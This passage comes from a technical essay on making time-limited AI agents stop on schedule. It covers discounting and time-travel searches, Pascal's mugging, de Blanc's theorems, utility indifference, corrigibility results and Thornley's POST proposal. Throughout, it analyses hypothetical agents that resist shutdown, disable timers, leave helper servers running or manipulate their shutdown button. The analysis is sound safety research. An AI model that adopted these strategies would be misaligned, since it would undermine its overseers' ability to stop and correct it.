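V has dropped out, so the result does not depend on how valuable the work is. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.001, t* is 6.91/0.105, or about 66 years. (If 10 per cent works like an interest rate, so that the agent divides by 1.1 each year, t* is about 72 years.)

Armstrong mentions that designers may discount far more steeply than this, perhaps by 90 per cent per second, to keep an agent's horizon short. Then d is 0.1, and t* in seconds is the number of times 1 must be divided by ten to reach q.

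| Probability that the search succeeds (q) | Discounting by 10 per cent a year | Discounting by 90 per cent a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44 years | 2 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66 years | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a billion | 197 years | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2,185 years | 100 seconds |

Steeper discounting makes the search begin sooner, so a designer who discounts steeply for safety makes this particular problem worse. Lowering the probability helps little, because t* grows only logarithmically as the probability falls. Some readers of Armstrong's example thought 0.1 per cent was far too high, one by hundreds of orders of magnitude. At a discount rate of 90 per cent a second, lowering the probability by a hundred orders of magnitude delays the search by 100 seconds.

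There is some evidence against time travel. A commenter on *Against Discount Rates*, a blog post about how to value the future, recalls the financial argument that time travellers would have exploited interest rates until they fell to zero. Interest rates are not zero, so presumably nobody can travel in time to invest. If the agent divided q by a thousand because of this argument, it would delay the search by another 66 years under the slower discounting and by another three seconds under the faster.

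The weights could also keep growing for times before the agent existed. A commenter on the same post calculates that at 5 per cent a year, an event 408 years earlier counts about 1.2 billion times as much. Even with a credence of 0.1 per cent, a trip back that far would be worth more than a million times as much as doing the same work today. An agent with weights like these would start searching in its first second and aim for the Big Bang. The designer can prevent this by giving no weight to anything before the agent's start, but the agent would still begin the search at t*.

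A commenter objected that Armstrong's example uses the wrong probability. Time travel might be possible but beyond the agent's abilities, or someone else might discover it anyway. The calculation should instead use how much the agent's own research raises the chance of reaching the past, and an hour of study might barely raise that chance.

This objection is correct, and the formula can account for it. Let c be the agent's credence that time travel is possible, and r the amount by which searching would raise its chance of success if time travel is possible. Then q is c times r. If c is one in a thousand and r is one in a million, q is one in a billion, and the search begins after 197 years or nine seconds instead of 66 years or three seconds. Including r therefore delays the search but doesn't prevent it unless r is exactly zero. r could be zero if a time machine led only to a separate past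 where nothing the agent did would affect its score, but the agent would have to be certain of this.

The objection may also mean that studying physics is the wrong way to look for a time machine, and the agent should first collect money and computers or train better researchers. But an agent that did these things would still be running long after its designer meant it to stop. In practice, a short run gives better protection. An accounting agent that discounts by 10 per cent a year and runs for an hour stops long before t*. Under a hard cut-off, though, ordinary work loses all its value at T, so t* equals T however small r is.

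### Why evidence does not settle the matter

Evidence can settle an agent's doubt about a clock, but it can't do so if the hypotheses fit everything the agent could observe, and if the possible gain grows faster than the agent's credence in them shrinks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described the second difficulty in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. It concerns agents that apply Occam's razor as a formula, basing their credence in each hypothesis on the length of the shortest program that describes it. In Solomonoff induction, the best-known version, each extra bit halves the credence. But a short program can produce an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. Adding one more arrow lengthens the description by only one character but produces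 an incomparably larger number.

In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside the simulation we live in to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. The shortest program that describes a world in which this threat is true must be long. If it is 1,000 bits longer than the ordinary description of the world, the agent's credence in the threat falls by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. But 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that dividing it by 10³⁰¹ makes no noticeable difference, so an agent that maximizes expected value will pay.

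Even without a stranger to make the threat, the accounting agent can form the hypothesis that someone outside a simulation will credit it with 3↑↑↑↑3 corrected errors if it is still running at minute 61. Putting that number into the stopping inequality gives a threshold far below any credence that a 1,000-bit description could produce. Yudkowsky points out that a person would dismiss the mugger as laughable, but a program has no such reaction unless someone builds it in. He considered giving less credence to hypotheses that require huge amounts of computation, but doubted that they are less likely, and he did not claim to have a solution.

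This problem arises when an agent with unlimited utility ties probability to simplicity, because a very simple hypothesis can have a very large payoff. Unlimited utility alone is not enough to cause it. If a payoff of n always had a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, the expected utility would be 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which adds up to 2. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that, under certain assumptions, no agent that combines unlimited utility with simplicity-based probabilities can avoid the problem.

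His agent sends a number to its environment and receives a number in reply, and its utility depends on the reply. It has already tried a finite set of inputs. The proof assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the replies so far, and that a program could calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. It also assumes that the size of the utility has no limit, and that a program could calculate a lower bound for it that also has no limit.

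De Blanc then builds a series of hypotheses. For any program that outputs a number N, there is a hypothesis that repeats all the known replies and answers the next input with something worth at least N points, positive or negative. He takes the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs. As j increases, this maximum grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. (It resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, the most that programs of a given size can produce before they halt.) The probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function, so for infinitely many hypotheses the size of the utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability. Each of these hypotheses adds or subtracts at least 1 from the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size doesn't converge, so the agent has no expected utilities to compare.

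The theorem involves only one action and one reply, so it does not depend on an endless future. Discounting doesn't help, because multiplying a reply's utility by a fixed factor still leaves that utility unlimited. A deadline doesn't help either if the agent could in principle score any number of points in its last minute.

An online discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, tests the theorem's assumptions. One participant tries to avoid the result by choosing a convenient set of possible worlds, and another replies that the theorem does not allow this because the set must include every computable function that fits the data. The thread also includes a complaint about the "weird constraint" that a program must be able to assign a number to a hypothesis without knowing whether the hypothesis is meaningful. The complaint is reasonable, but dropping the constraint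 would mean giving up the usual simplicity-based priors.

A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. It shows that if utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit, expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. The penalty for each minute of lateness solved the problem of a lost reward, but if that penalty can grow forever, utility has no lower limit and the designer faces this second problem.

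The proof also shows why experience doesn't rule out the strange hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis correctly predicts everything the agent has seen and differs from ordinary physics only in what happens next. By Bayes' theorem, its probability after the evidence is its earlier probability divided by the overall probability the agent gave to that evidence. The divisor is at most 1, so the hypothesis can't become less probable. For example, suppose the agent starts with a credence of one in a trillion that its world will behave normally for an hour and then produce a vast reward. After an hour of normal behaviour, that credence is still at least one in a trillion. The same evidence raises the agent's credence in ordinary physics by the same factor, so the ratio between the two credences doesn't change.

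An important limit of this result is that it assumes an agent whose utility comes entirely from its own perceptions. De Blanc compares this agent to a person who cares about perceiving their family and friends but not about the people themselves, and calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption. It matters a great deal for a time-limited goal. Suppose the accounting agent's utility depends only on what its screen displays in its first 60 steps, with at most 100 errors a step. Its score can never exceed 6,000, so the theorem doesn't apply. With a penalty of 5, the threshold can't fall below about 1 in 1,200, which ordinary evidence can often reach. After the sixtieth step, the score is fixed in every possible world, so the agent can gain nothing more under any hypothesis about physics.

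The model achieves this partly by giving the agent a perfect record of its past and counting time in steps, so the agent can't doubt its memory or its clock. But the firm wants errors removed from its actual books, and a goal about the books brings back the possibility that they differ from what the screen displayed. De Blanc thought his argument might extend to some goals of this kind but did not prove it. He listed several possible solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses, and said the simplest may be to put a limit on utility.

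Even when expected utilities exist, there may be no best action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. The paper's guarantee that such an agent has a best policy requires a continuous utility function, roughly one that gives two histories nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. In the paper's counterexample, the agent should take a certain action at some point but always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best. The reward B for being off at every later moment is not continuous, because two histories can agree for a million years and still differ in utility by B if the agent turns back on the next day in one of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though a best policy may still exist. A reward for being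 off during the first day after T is continuous.

### Whether improbable gains cancel out

So far every strange hypothesis has favoured carrying on, but others favour stopping. For example, the simulation's owners might reward the agent with 3↑↑↑↑3 points for switching off on time. If the agent finds this exactly as likely as the opposite, the two vast numbers cancel and it decides on ordinary considerations.

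Philosophers have long answered Pascal's original wager this way. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. His critics replied that there are many possible gods, including some who might reward only atheists, and that one infinite reward is as good as another. Finite rewards differ in size, so it is harder to claim that they cancel. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*, which is based on Yudkowsky's problem, the mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite" and that the offer involves no infinite values.

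With finite gains, the cancellation has to be almost perfect. Let p₊ be the agent's credence that carrying on brings a gain of G, and p₋ its credence that stopping does. The net gain from carrying on is (p₊ − p₋)G. Suppose G is 10³⁰, p₊ is one in a trillion, and p₋ is smaller by one part in a million. The credences then differ by only 10⁻¹⁸, but the net gain is a trillion points. As *Pascal's Mugging* puts it, "tiny differentials" in the probabilities would dominate the agent's action. Under a hard cut-off, where L is zero, even a net gain of a billionth of a point would be enough to make the agent carry on.

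Many random contributions don't cancel exactly either. If a million independent hypotheses each add or subtract 0.001 points at random, their total is typically about 1 point from zero, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of hypotheses. This is far less than the 1,000 points they would contribute if they all favoured the same action, but it is still enough to outweigh a penalty of 1. If the contributions themselves keep growing, adding more of them makes the total swing more widely. The running total of 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + 16 − … goes from 1 to −1, 3, −5 and 11, and never converges. De Blanc found that expected utility is likewise undefined, rather than zero, when utility is unlimited in both directions.

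Exact cancellation is plausible when the agent has no information favouring either side. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* notes that typing a meaningless string of letters might cause a catastrophe in some world outside ours, but that there is no reason to think this more likely than the string preventing one. The agent's choice between two circuits for switching itself off may be like this, but its choice between switching off and carrying on is not, because several things it knows bear differently on those two options.

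Doubts about the clock are the clearest case. If the hour isn't over, the agent can find more errors by carrying on, and there is no equally natural hypothesis on which a slow clock makes stopping more valuable than the agent already thinks it is. Switching off is also irreversible, so across a wide range of strange worlds only an agent that is still running can gain anything. The possible gains therefore favour carrying on, even if the agent has no idea which of those worlds it might be in.

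A person can also upset the balance. Anyone who wanted the accounting agent to keep working could send it a message at minute 59 promising an immense reward. Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued over whether the mugger's claim is evidence, since people tell the truth more often than chance would suggest but are less believable when they make outrageous claims for money. The two effects are very unlikely to be exactly equal, so the claim is evidence one way or the other.

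The possibility that the agent is being tested may be the best counterweight to a tiny chance of a huge reward for continuing. Developers often run software in simulations before releasing it, so an agent that suspects it is in one might reasonably think that someone is checking whether it stops on time. Suppose it assigns this a probability of one in a thousand and would lose 100 points by failing the test. Continuing then carries an expected loss of a tenth of a point, which outweighs a one-in-a-trillion chance of a reward below 100 billion points. A larger reward would reverse the decision, and if utility has no limit, the agent can always think of a larger one.

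## Removing the agent's reason to care when it stops

A designer can try to outweigh the improbable gains with a larger penalty for lateness, but the agent still has a reason to keep running and will look for ways around the penalty. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a study of machines that accept correction, compares this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The researchers would rather find a design in which the agent never has the unwanted reason.

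Tyler's answer to Omohundro is a proposal of this kind. Shulman's objection assumes that the agent loses a great deal if it switches off by mistake. Tyler replies that designers choose the value of being off and can keep it "dynamically equal" to the expected utility of staying on. The agent then loses nothing by switching off, even if the hour is not over.

### A credit for being off

Suppose the accounting agent reaches T with a credence p of one in a million in improbable physics. It would gain a billion points by carrying on if improbable physics is true, and lose 1 point if it is false. Carrying on is therefore worth about 999 points more than stopping. Tyler's rule gives the agent a credit for switching off, equal to the net value of carrying on:

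credit = pG − (1 − p)L

Both actions are now worth 999 points. If p fell to one in 100 million, both would be worth 9 points. Because the credit changes with p, the two actions are always worth the same, so p doesn't affect the agent's choice between them.

But a tie gives the agent no reason to switch off either, because the rule cancels the penalty for lateness along with the improbable gain. The designer could add a hundredth of a point for stopping, which would break the tie in favor of stopping at any value of p. Alternatively, something other than the agent could cut the power, so that the agent only has to avoid interfering.

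Armstrong (2010) works out the second option in *Utility indifference*. He imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against humanity. Ordinarily the AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would leave both alone, because taking control of them would complicate its plan and make it more likely to fail.

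In Armstrong's formula, shutdown depends on a random event such as a quantum measurement. Suppose a device takes a measurement at T and cuts the accounting agent's power if the result is 1, but leaves it on if the result is 0. Armstrong groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility if the result is 1 and U₀ the average utility if it is 0. He then replaces the original utility u with a corrected utility v:

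v = u, if the result is 0

v = u − U₁ + U₀, if the result is 1

The average of v when the result is 1 is U₁ − U₁ + U₀, which is U₀, the same as when the result is 0. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the odds. If it has found 10 errors by T, then under the original utility a power cut is worth 10 and staying on is worth 1,009. The correction adds 999 to every world in which the power goes off, so both outcomes are worth 1,009 and tampering with the device would be wasted effort.

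The correction has to depend on the history up to the measurement, so the value assigned to a power cut can vary even though the utility function itself never changes. If the designer fixed the credit at 999 points in advance and a second clock then lowered p to one in a trillion, staying on would be worth almost nothing extra, and the agent would give up points to make sure its power went off. If the evidence instead raised p tenfold, it would give up points to keep the power on. Nick Bostrom found this flaw in an early version of Armstrong's idea, and grouping worlds by their shared history repairs it.

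Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because the agent can't easily change the probability of the outcome. If the agent became certain that the power would go off, there would be no worlds left from which to calculate U₀, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The device must therefore leave some chance, however small, that the agent stays on.

The average can fail to exist for another reason. De Blanc's theorems show that when utility has no limit, an agent with simplicity-based credences may have no defined expected utility for staying on. Tyler's rule then has no number to match.

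### Planning for a run that never happens

The credit makes the agent indifferent to stopping at T, but the agent knows from the start that it will receive the credit. Soares, Armstrong and colleagues prove that before shutdown, an agent with this kind of credit acts exactly as if it believed that nobody would shut it down. Even if it knows that its power will go off at one o'clock, it does best to prepare for the time after that, because the credit equals the value of everything it would have achieved then.

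A time-limited agent may spend its time on this preparation instead of its assigned work. Suppose the accounting agent could spend its hour on research that would raise the billion-point gain by 2 per cent if improbable physics were true. The research would raise its credit at T by about 20 points, while reading ledgers for an hour would earn 10. The agent would therefore ignore the ledgers, study improbable physics until one o'clock and then let its power go off.

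Tyler's rule thus answers the objection about stopping, but it lets the improbable worlds determine what the agent does in the hour before it stops. The rule also removes one advantage of a hard cut-off, because an agent that receives a credit for a long future has a reason to break into a second computer right up to the last minute.

### What the credit fails to protect

Soares and colleagues analyse a three-step model in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The researchers want the agent to shut down if the button is pressed, but not to try to cause or prevent the press. It should build only helpers that also shut down, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

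Utility indifference fails the requirement about helpers. Suppose the accounting agent has rented ten servers and would need a minute to arrange for them to stop when it does. In that minute it could find, on average, a sixth of an error. The designer subtracts 1,000 points if the servers run on after a shutdown. But the penalty lowers U₁, and the formula adds back whatever U₁ loses, so the agent's final score is no worse. The agent therefore spends the minute looking for errors and leaves the servers running. Soares and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind, however large, would make the agent accept even the smallest loss on its normal goal.

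They add that Armstrong's own version, in a paper then forthcoming, avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees and says Armstrong's agents fail in the same way. Thornley is right about the 2010 formula, because subtracting U₁ cancels any harm the agent's earlier choices do to the shutdown.

The model also has a problem that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. For example, an agent might get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the average utility without a press would be 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 points after a press, so building the arm raises its expected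 utility to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

An agent that took improbable physics seriously could do this on a much larger scale. In its first minute, it could build a switch that cut its own power unless a test showed that physics was strange. The power would then stay on only in worlds with strange physics, and the credit would rise from 999 points to about a billion. The firm would lose an hour's work. Soares and colleagues warn of worse cases, in which an agent that can't reach its own button commits itself to doing damage after bad news so that people will press the button.

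In this model the coin lands at the same moment as the button press, so the correction averages over heads and tails. Armstrong's grouping by history would prevent the trick if the coin landed first and the shutdown then depended on a measurement with a fixed probability. The correction would then compare worlds with tails only with each other, so the agent would gain nothing by arranging a shutdown in them. When people press the button because they are worried, the probability of a press is not fixed in this way.

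### Making being off worth more than anything else

Tyler also suggests making being off worth more to the agent than concluding that the world is an illusion. This would remove the tie, but the designer has to choose carefully how much more it is worth. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if nobody presses its button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. It can spend 1 point of normal utility to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

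| Utility of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent a press | Try to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutdown is worth as much as the best it could do otherwise. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if the shutdown payoff is far enough below this level, and a reason to cause the press if the payoff is far enough above it. If interfering with the button has a downside for the agent, a payoff close to this level is enough to make it leave the button alone.

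A time limit changes this slightly, because the designer wants the agent to prefer being off after T. As with simulations, the reward for being off must then exceed the most the agent could gain by carrying on, which is possible only if that gain is bounded. If it is unbounded, even a reward of a billion points can be too small, because a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ points is worth 10 billion.

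Raising the reward further makes the agent useless before it makes it safe. With a billion points at stake, an extra risk of one in 100 million of failing to switch off costs 10 points, as much as the agent could earn in an hour. It would refuse to open a ledger if this added even that much risk. An upper limit on utility, which Tyler's suggestion needs anyway, might stop the agent without any special reward. (Some designers accept the lost work and make shutdown the whole goal.)

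### Correcting a discounting agent as it runs

Armstrong has applied the idea of a compensating credit to the search for a way back in time. His discounting agent starts searching after about 66 years because its early years still have full weight. At year 70, ordinary work is worth about 0.0006 of what it was worth at the start, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning to the start is worth 0.001 on the same scale.

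He proposes changing the agent's utility function while it runs. At each correction, the designers reduce the weight of everything in the agent's past, perhaps to zero. They could also make the weights decrease in both directions from the present, so the present always matters most. The agent would normally resist a change that made its old plans worthless, so the designers credit it with the utility it loses. In the example, that is about 0.0004 of the original value of the work. They repeat the correction regularly, perhaps continuously, so the agent's past is never worth more than its present.

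Armstrong admits that this is "not a perfect cure". The agent could build helpers that spend a century researching time travel and gathering resources, then return to the present. The agent gives no weight to the past but still values the present, and the helpers could greatly increase what it achieves now. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worthwhile if the helpers could bring back more than a thousand times what the agent could achieve alone. Armstrong suggests limiting how much utility the agent can have at any one moment. A limit of a hundred times its normal achievement would make the plan worth only a tenth of ordinary work. He would relax the limit for later times to give the agent more freedom.

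The correction also does not resolve doubts about the clock. If the accounting agent's clock is ten minutes fast, the last ten minutes are still in the future and keep their full weight.

### Why a perfect balance is hard to keep

Each of these credits has to match the value of staying on. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that show why this balance is fragile, and they cover a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues studied.

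The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the agent thinks at least one step ahead, wants a better chance of getting what it prefers, and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Under these and a few technical conditions, it will try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and try to cause it if it prefers to be off. An agent of this kind is therefore safe only if it has no preference either way.

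The second theorem shows how rarely that happens. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options or counts them as exactly equal, then each short run can tie with at most one long run, because finding one more fact breaks the tie. Of the 36 possible pairs of one short and one long run, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

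The third theorem adds that the agent will often accept a loss to satisfy its preference. Suppose it would rather find 4 facts now and 8 later than 5 now and 5 later, and would rather find 5 now and 5 later than find 5 now and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers the first option to the last, so it will give up a fact now to keep running. A more patient agent will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

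The theorems don't apply to Armstrong's correction because it violates the condition that an agent's preference between two prospects must not depend on what else is available. Thornley gives up completeness instead.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the agent's start to its shutdown. An agent trained this way would have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but no preference between any two of different lengths.

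Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. A person might lack a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavours, which must have different utilities.

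A person's gap would close if the mint became bad enough, but a POST agent's gap between runs of different lengths never closes. The agent has no preference between a 60-minute run that finds 10 errors and a 61-minute run that finds 3↑↑↑↑3. The huge numbers that outweigh any fixed reward therefore don't affect this comparison.

In real choices, however, an agent is never certain how long it will run. Thornley argues that this uncertainty need not make the agent return to maximizing expected utility, because a competent agent never gives a possible length zero probability, for the same reason that Shulman's machine never rules out being mistaken. Every action therefore leaves the same lengths possible and changes only how likely each one is and what the agent achieves in it.

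Thornley expects that competent agents won't give anything up to change the odds among outcomes when they have no preference among them, partly because training would discourage such waste. For example, suppose an ice cream shop chooses a customer's free flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to make one more likely. Together with POST and a few further conditions, this principle implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

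His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can allow its shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| Action | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Expected paperclips | Sum over the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90 per cent likely) | 3 (10 per cent likely) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 (10 per cent likely) | 2 (90 per cent likely) | 1.8 | 2 |

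An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting makes a long run much more likely. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown.

Neutrality alone doesn't determine every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user a dollar now or make an investment that pays 3 dollars later if the agent is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the run is short, and investing is better if it is long. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible run length and ignores how probable the lengths are. Taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

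The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among runs of any one length, that its preferences are transitive, and that training has fixed how it weighs gains in one length against gains in another. Suppose option X is worth 1 in a short run and 6 in a long one, while Y is worth 2 and 3. Consider a slightly worse version of X, worth 0.9 and 5.9, with both lengths equally likely. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers X to this version. Moving 1.2 points from the long run to the short one gives 2.1 and 4.7. The agent is indifferent to this change because training has made a point count equally in either length. The result is better than Y in both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Y. By transitivity, the agent therefore prefers X to Y, which matches the order of their totals, 7 and 5.

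A Neutrality+ agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it cannot affect how long it runs. It needs no false beliefs, because it can know that it could change the odds of each length and not care. The designer can also choose how much weight the agent gives each length. For example, training the agent to value a dollar in a run of one length the same as 50 cents in a run of another makes it treat the first length as half as likely as the second. A designer could give almost no weight to runs longer than an hour and so avoid the main fault of Armstrong's agents, which is that they invest for a future they will probably not have.

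### Testing POST against improbable physics

A neutral agent neither seeks nor resists shutdown, so the designer still needs a separate timer. Thornley suggests defining shutdown by a particular signal, and the length of a run by when that signal arrives. The signal should physically cut the power, because the agent's preferences don't cover anything that happens after the signal.

Suppose the timer will send its signal at minute 60, with one chance in a thousand that it fails. At minute 59 the accounting agent could spend its last minute disabling the timer, losing a sixth of an error's worth of work. As before, it has a one-in-a-million credence in a billion-point gain if it keeps running, worth 1,000 points in expectation. If it leaves the timer alone, a short run is worth 10 points and a long run 1,010. If it disables the timer, these become about 9.8 and 1,009.8. An ordinary maximiser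 disables the timer, because that makes a long run nearly certain. A Neutrality+ agent leaves it alone, because disabling it is worse whether the run is short or long. The improbable gain adds the same 1,000 points to a long run under either action, so it doesn't affect this comparison.

POST deals with doubts about the clock, because those doubts matter only by making a longer run seem valuable. It doesn't stop the agent from pursuing an improbable gain within the hour. Suppose the agent gives a one in 10¹⁵ chance to harnessing unlimited computation before minute 60 and correcting 10²⁰ errors. Trying this has an expected value of 100,000 points in runs of every length, while reading ledgers is worth 10. The agent therefore tries it, then lets the timer switch it off. If utility has no limit, the agent's options may not even have an expected utility among runs of a single length, which the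 proof of Neutrality+ requires. For the agent to do its job, POST has to be combined with a limit on utility or on the influence of small probabilities.

The length of a run can also be evidence about the world. Thornley changes the paperclip example so that surviving after resisting shutdown shows the agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the long run. Allowing shutdown still scores 4, but resisting now scores 0 + 10 = 10, because the agent ignores the probability of surviving but still counts survival as evidence of its power.

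Improbable physics makes this problem worse. Suppose the accounting agent knows a way around the timer that works only if physics is strange. If it tries this and is still running at minute 61, either the timer has failed, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance, or physics is strange. Its credence in strange physics then rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the long run is worth about a million points instead of 1,010. If short and long runs count equally, the agent tries the trick. If the designer has made longer runs count for only a billionth as much, the million points count as a thousandth of a point, and the agent keeps working. A large enough possible gain would still outweigh that reduction.

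Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. If surviving after great effort is evidence of power, surviving after very little effort is stronger evidence. In his example, the agent expects 11 paperclips in the long run from a feeble attempt to resist and only 10 from a determined one, so it makes the feeble attempt, which raises its chance of survival by just 0.01 percentage points. This reply works for strange physics too, since the agent would spend a second on the trick instead of a minute and the timer would almost certainly switch it off. He also expects the evidence to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is. That is less reassuring for strange physics, because some strange hypotheses fit everything the agent could learn before the timer goes off.

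A neutral agent can also manage the news. Thornley thinks it would usually commit itself to shutting down at once unless it gets the very best news, and he calls this behavior fairly benign. But for the accounting agent, the best news might be that physics is strange, in which case it would almost always stop in its first minute, without reading the ledgers. Thornley proposes making the agent lose something by committing itself this way, which again requires some limit on what it could gain.

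Indifference to the odds of shutdown can lead to bad choices even without strange physics. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user 1 dollar legally or steal 2 dollars, and it will earn 100 more if it is still running at the next step. Shutdown is 99 per cent likely if it steals and 1 per cent likely if it works honestly. Honest work has an expected value of 100 dollars and stealing about 3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is then shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. That is reasonable for small thefts, but not for an agent that can do irreversible damage in an hour.

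Helpers also remain a difficulty. Thornley points out that a neutral agent that copies itself produces neutral copies, and that making a capable non-neutral agent would probably require a separate training process, which people could watch for. But the accounting agent's rented servers may run ordinary programs that have no preferences, and neutrality gives the agent no reason to stop them.

### Would the gaps in its preferences close?

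An agent with incomplete preferences can trade its way to a worse outcome, much like Omohundro's driver, who burns fuel circling between three cities. Suppose the agent holds a long run that finds 12 errors. A trader offers to exchange it for a short run that finds 10, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers a long run that finds 11, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with a worse long run than it started with. Omohundro and Yudkowsky have both argued along these lines. An agent that saw the danger might protect itself by ranking all its options, but it would then have preferences about when it stops and would no longer satisfy POST.

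Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by keeping to a plan. It could accept the short run but refuse any later offer that was worse than the long run it gave up. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice between two options then depends on what it has turned down in the past. Thornley answers that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, not whether doing so is rational. Such trades should also be rare in practice, because they require options that differ completely in length. Every real option leaves every length possible, so Neutrality+ lets the agent rank nearly everything it could be offered.

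The reply shows that an agent need not complete its preferences, but it doesn't show that a trained agent will leave them incomplete. Neutral agents also violate Independence, another standard condition of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Traders can exploit that violation too, and Thornley accepts that it might push agents to change their preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult and to use up resources, and he thinks a neutral agent would make them in whatever way uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. He and his colleagues have begun with simple experiments to test whether training can produce agents with these preferences at all.

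## Making shutdown the goal

A neutral agent lets a timer stop it but does nothing to help the timer work. Some researchers have proposed an agent whose main goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would normally press its off switch immediately, so its designers keep the switch out of reach and offer access in return for work. The accounting agent, for example, might get access when it has found 10 errors or when the hour is up, whichever comes first.

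Making shutdown the goal avoids the doubt Shulman raised about the clock. An agent that seeks only shutdown has no use for extra time, so it presses the switch as soon as it can, whatever the true time is. Improbable physics still matters, because the agent can doubt whether the switch will turn it off.

### Death in a model of a universal agent

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, asked what death would mean for AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. At each step AIXI acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Some of its hypotheses give the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1, because no program can identify in advance all the hypotheses that will at some point stop making predictions. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall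 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

For example, if a hypothesis assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two possible percepts, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying at that step.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to program this 0, because percepts that never arrive add nothing to the total reward. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if all rewards are positive, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can, because death is then the best outcome.

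This is unusual, because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50 per cent chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. A reward at the first step counts for half its value, one at the second step for a quarter, and so on. The second row below subtracts 3 from both rewards.

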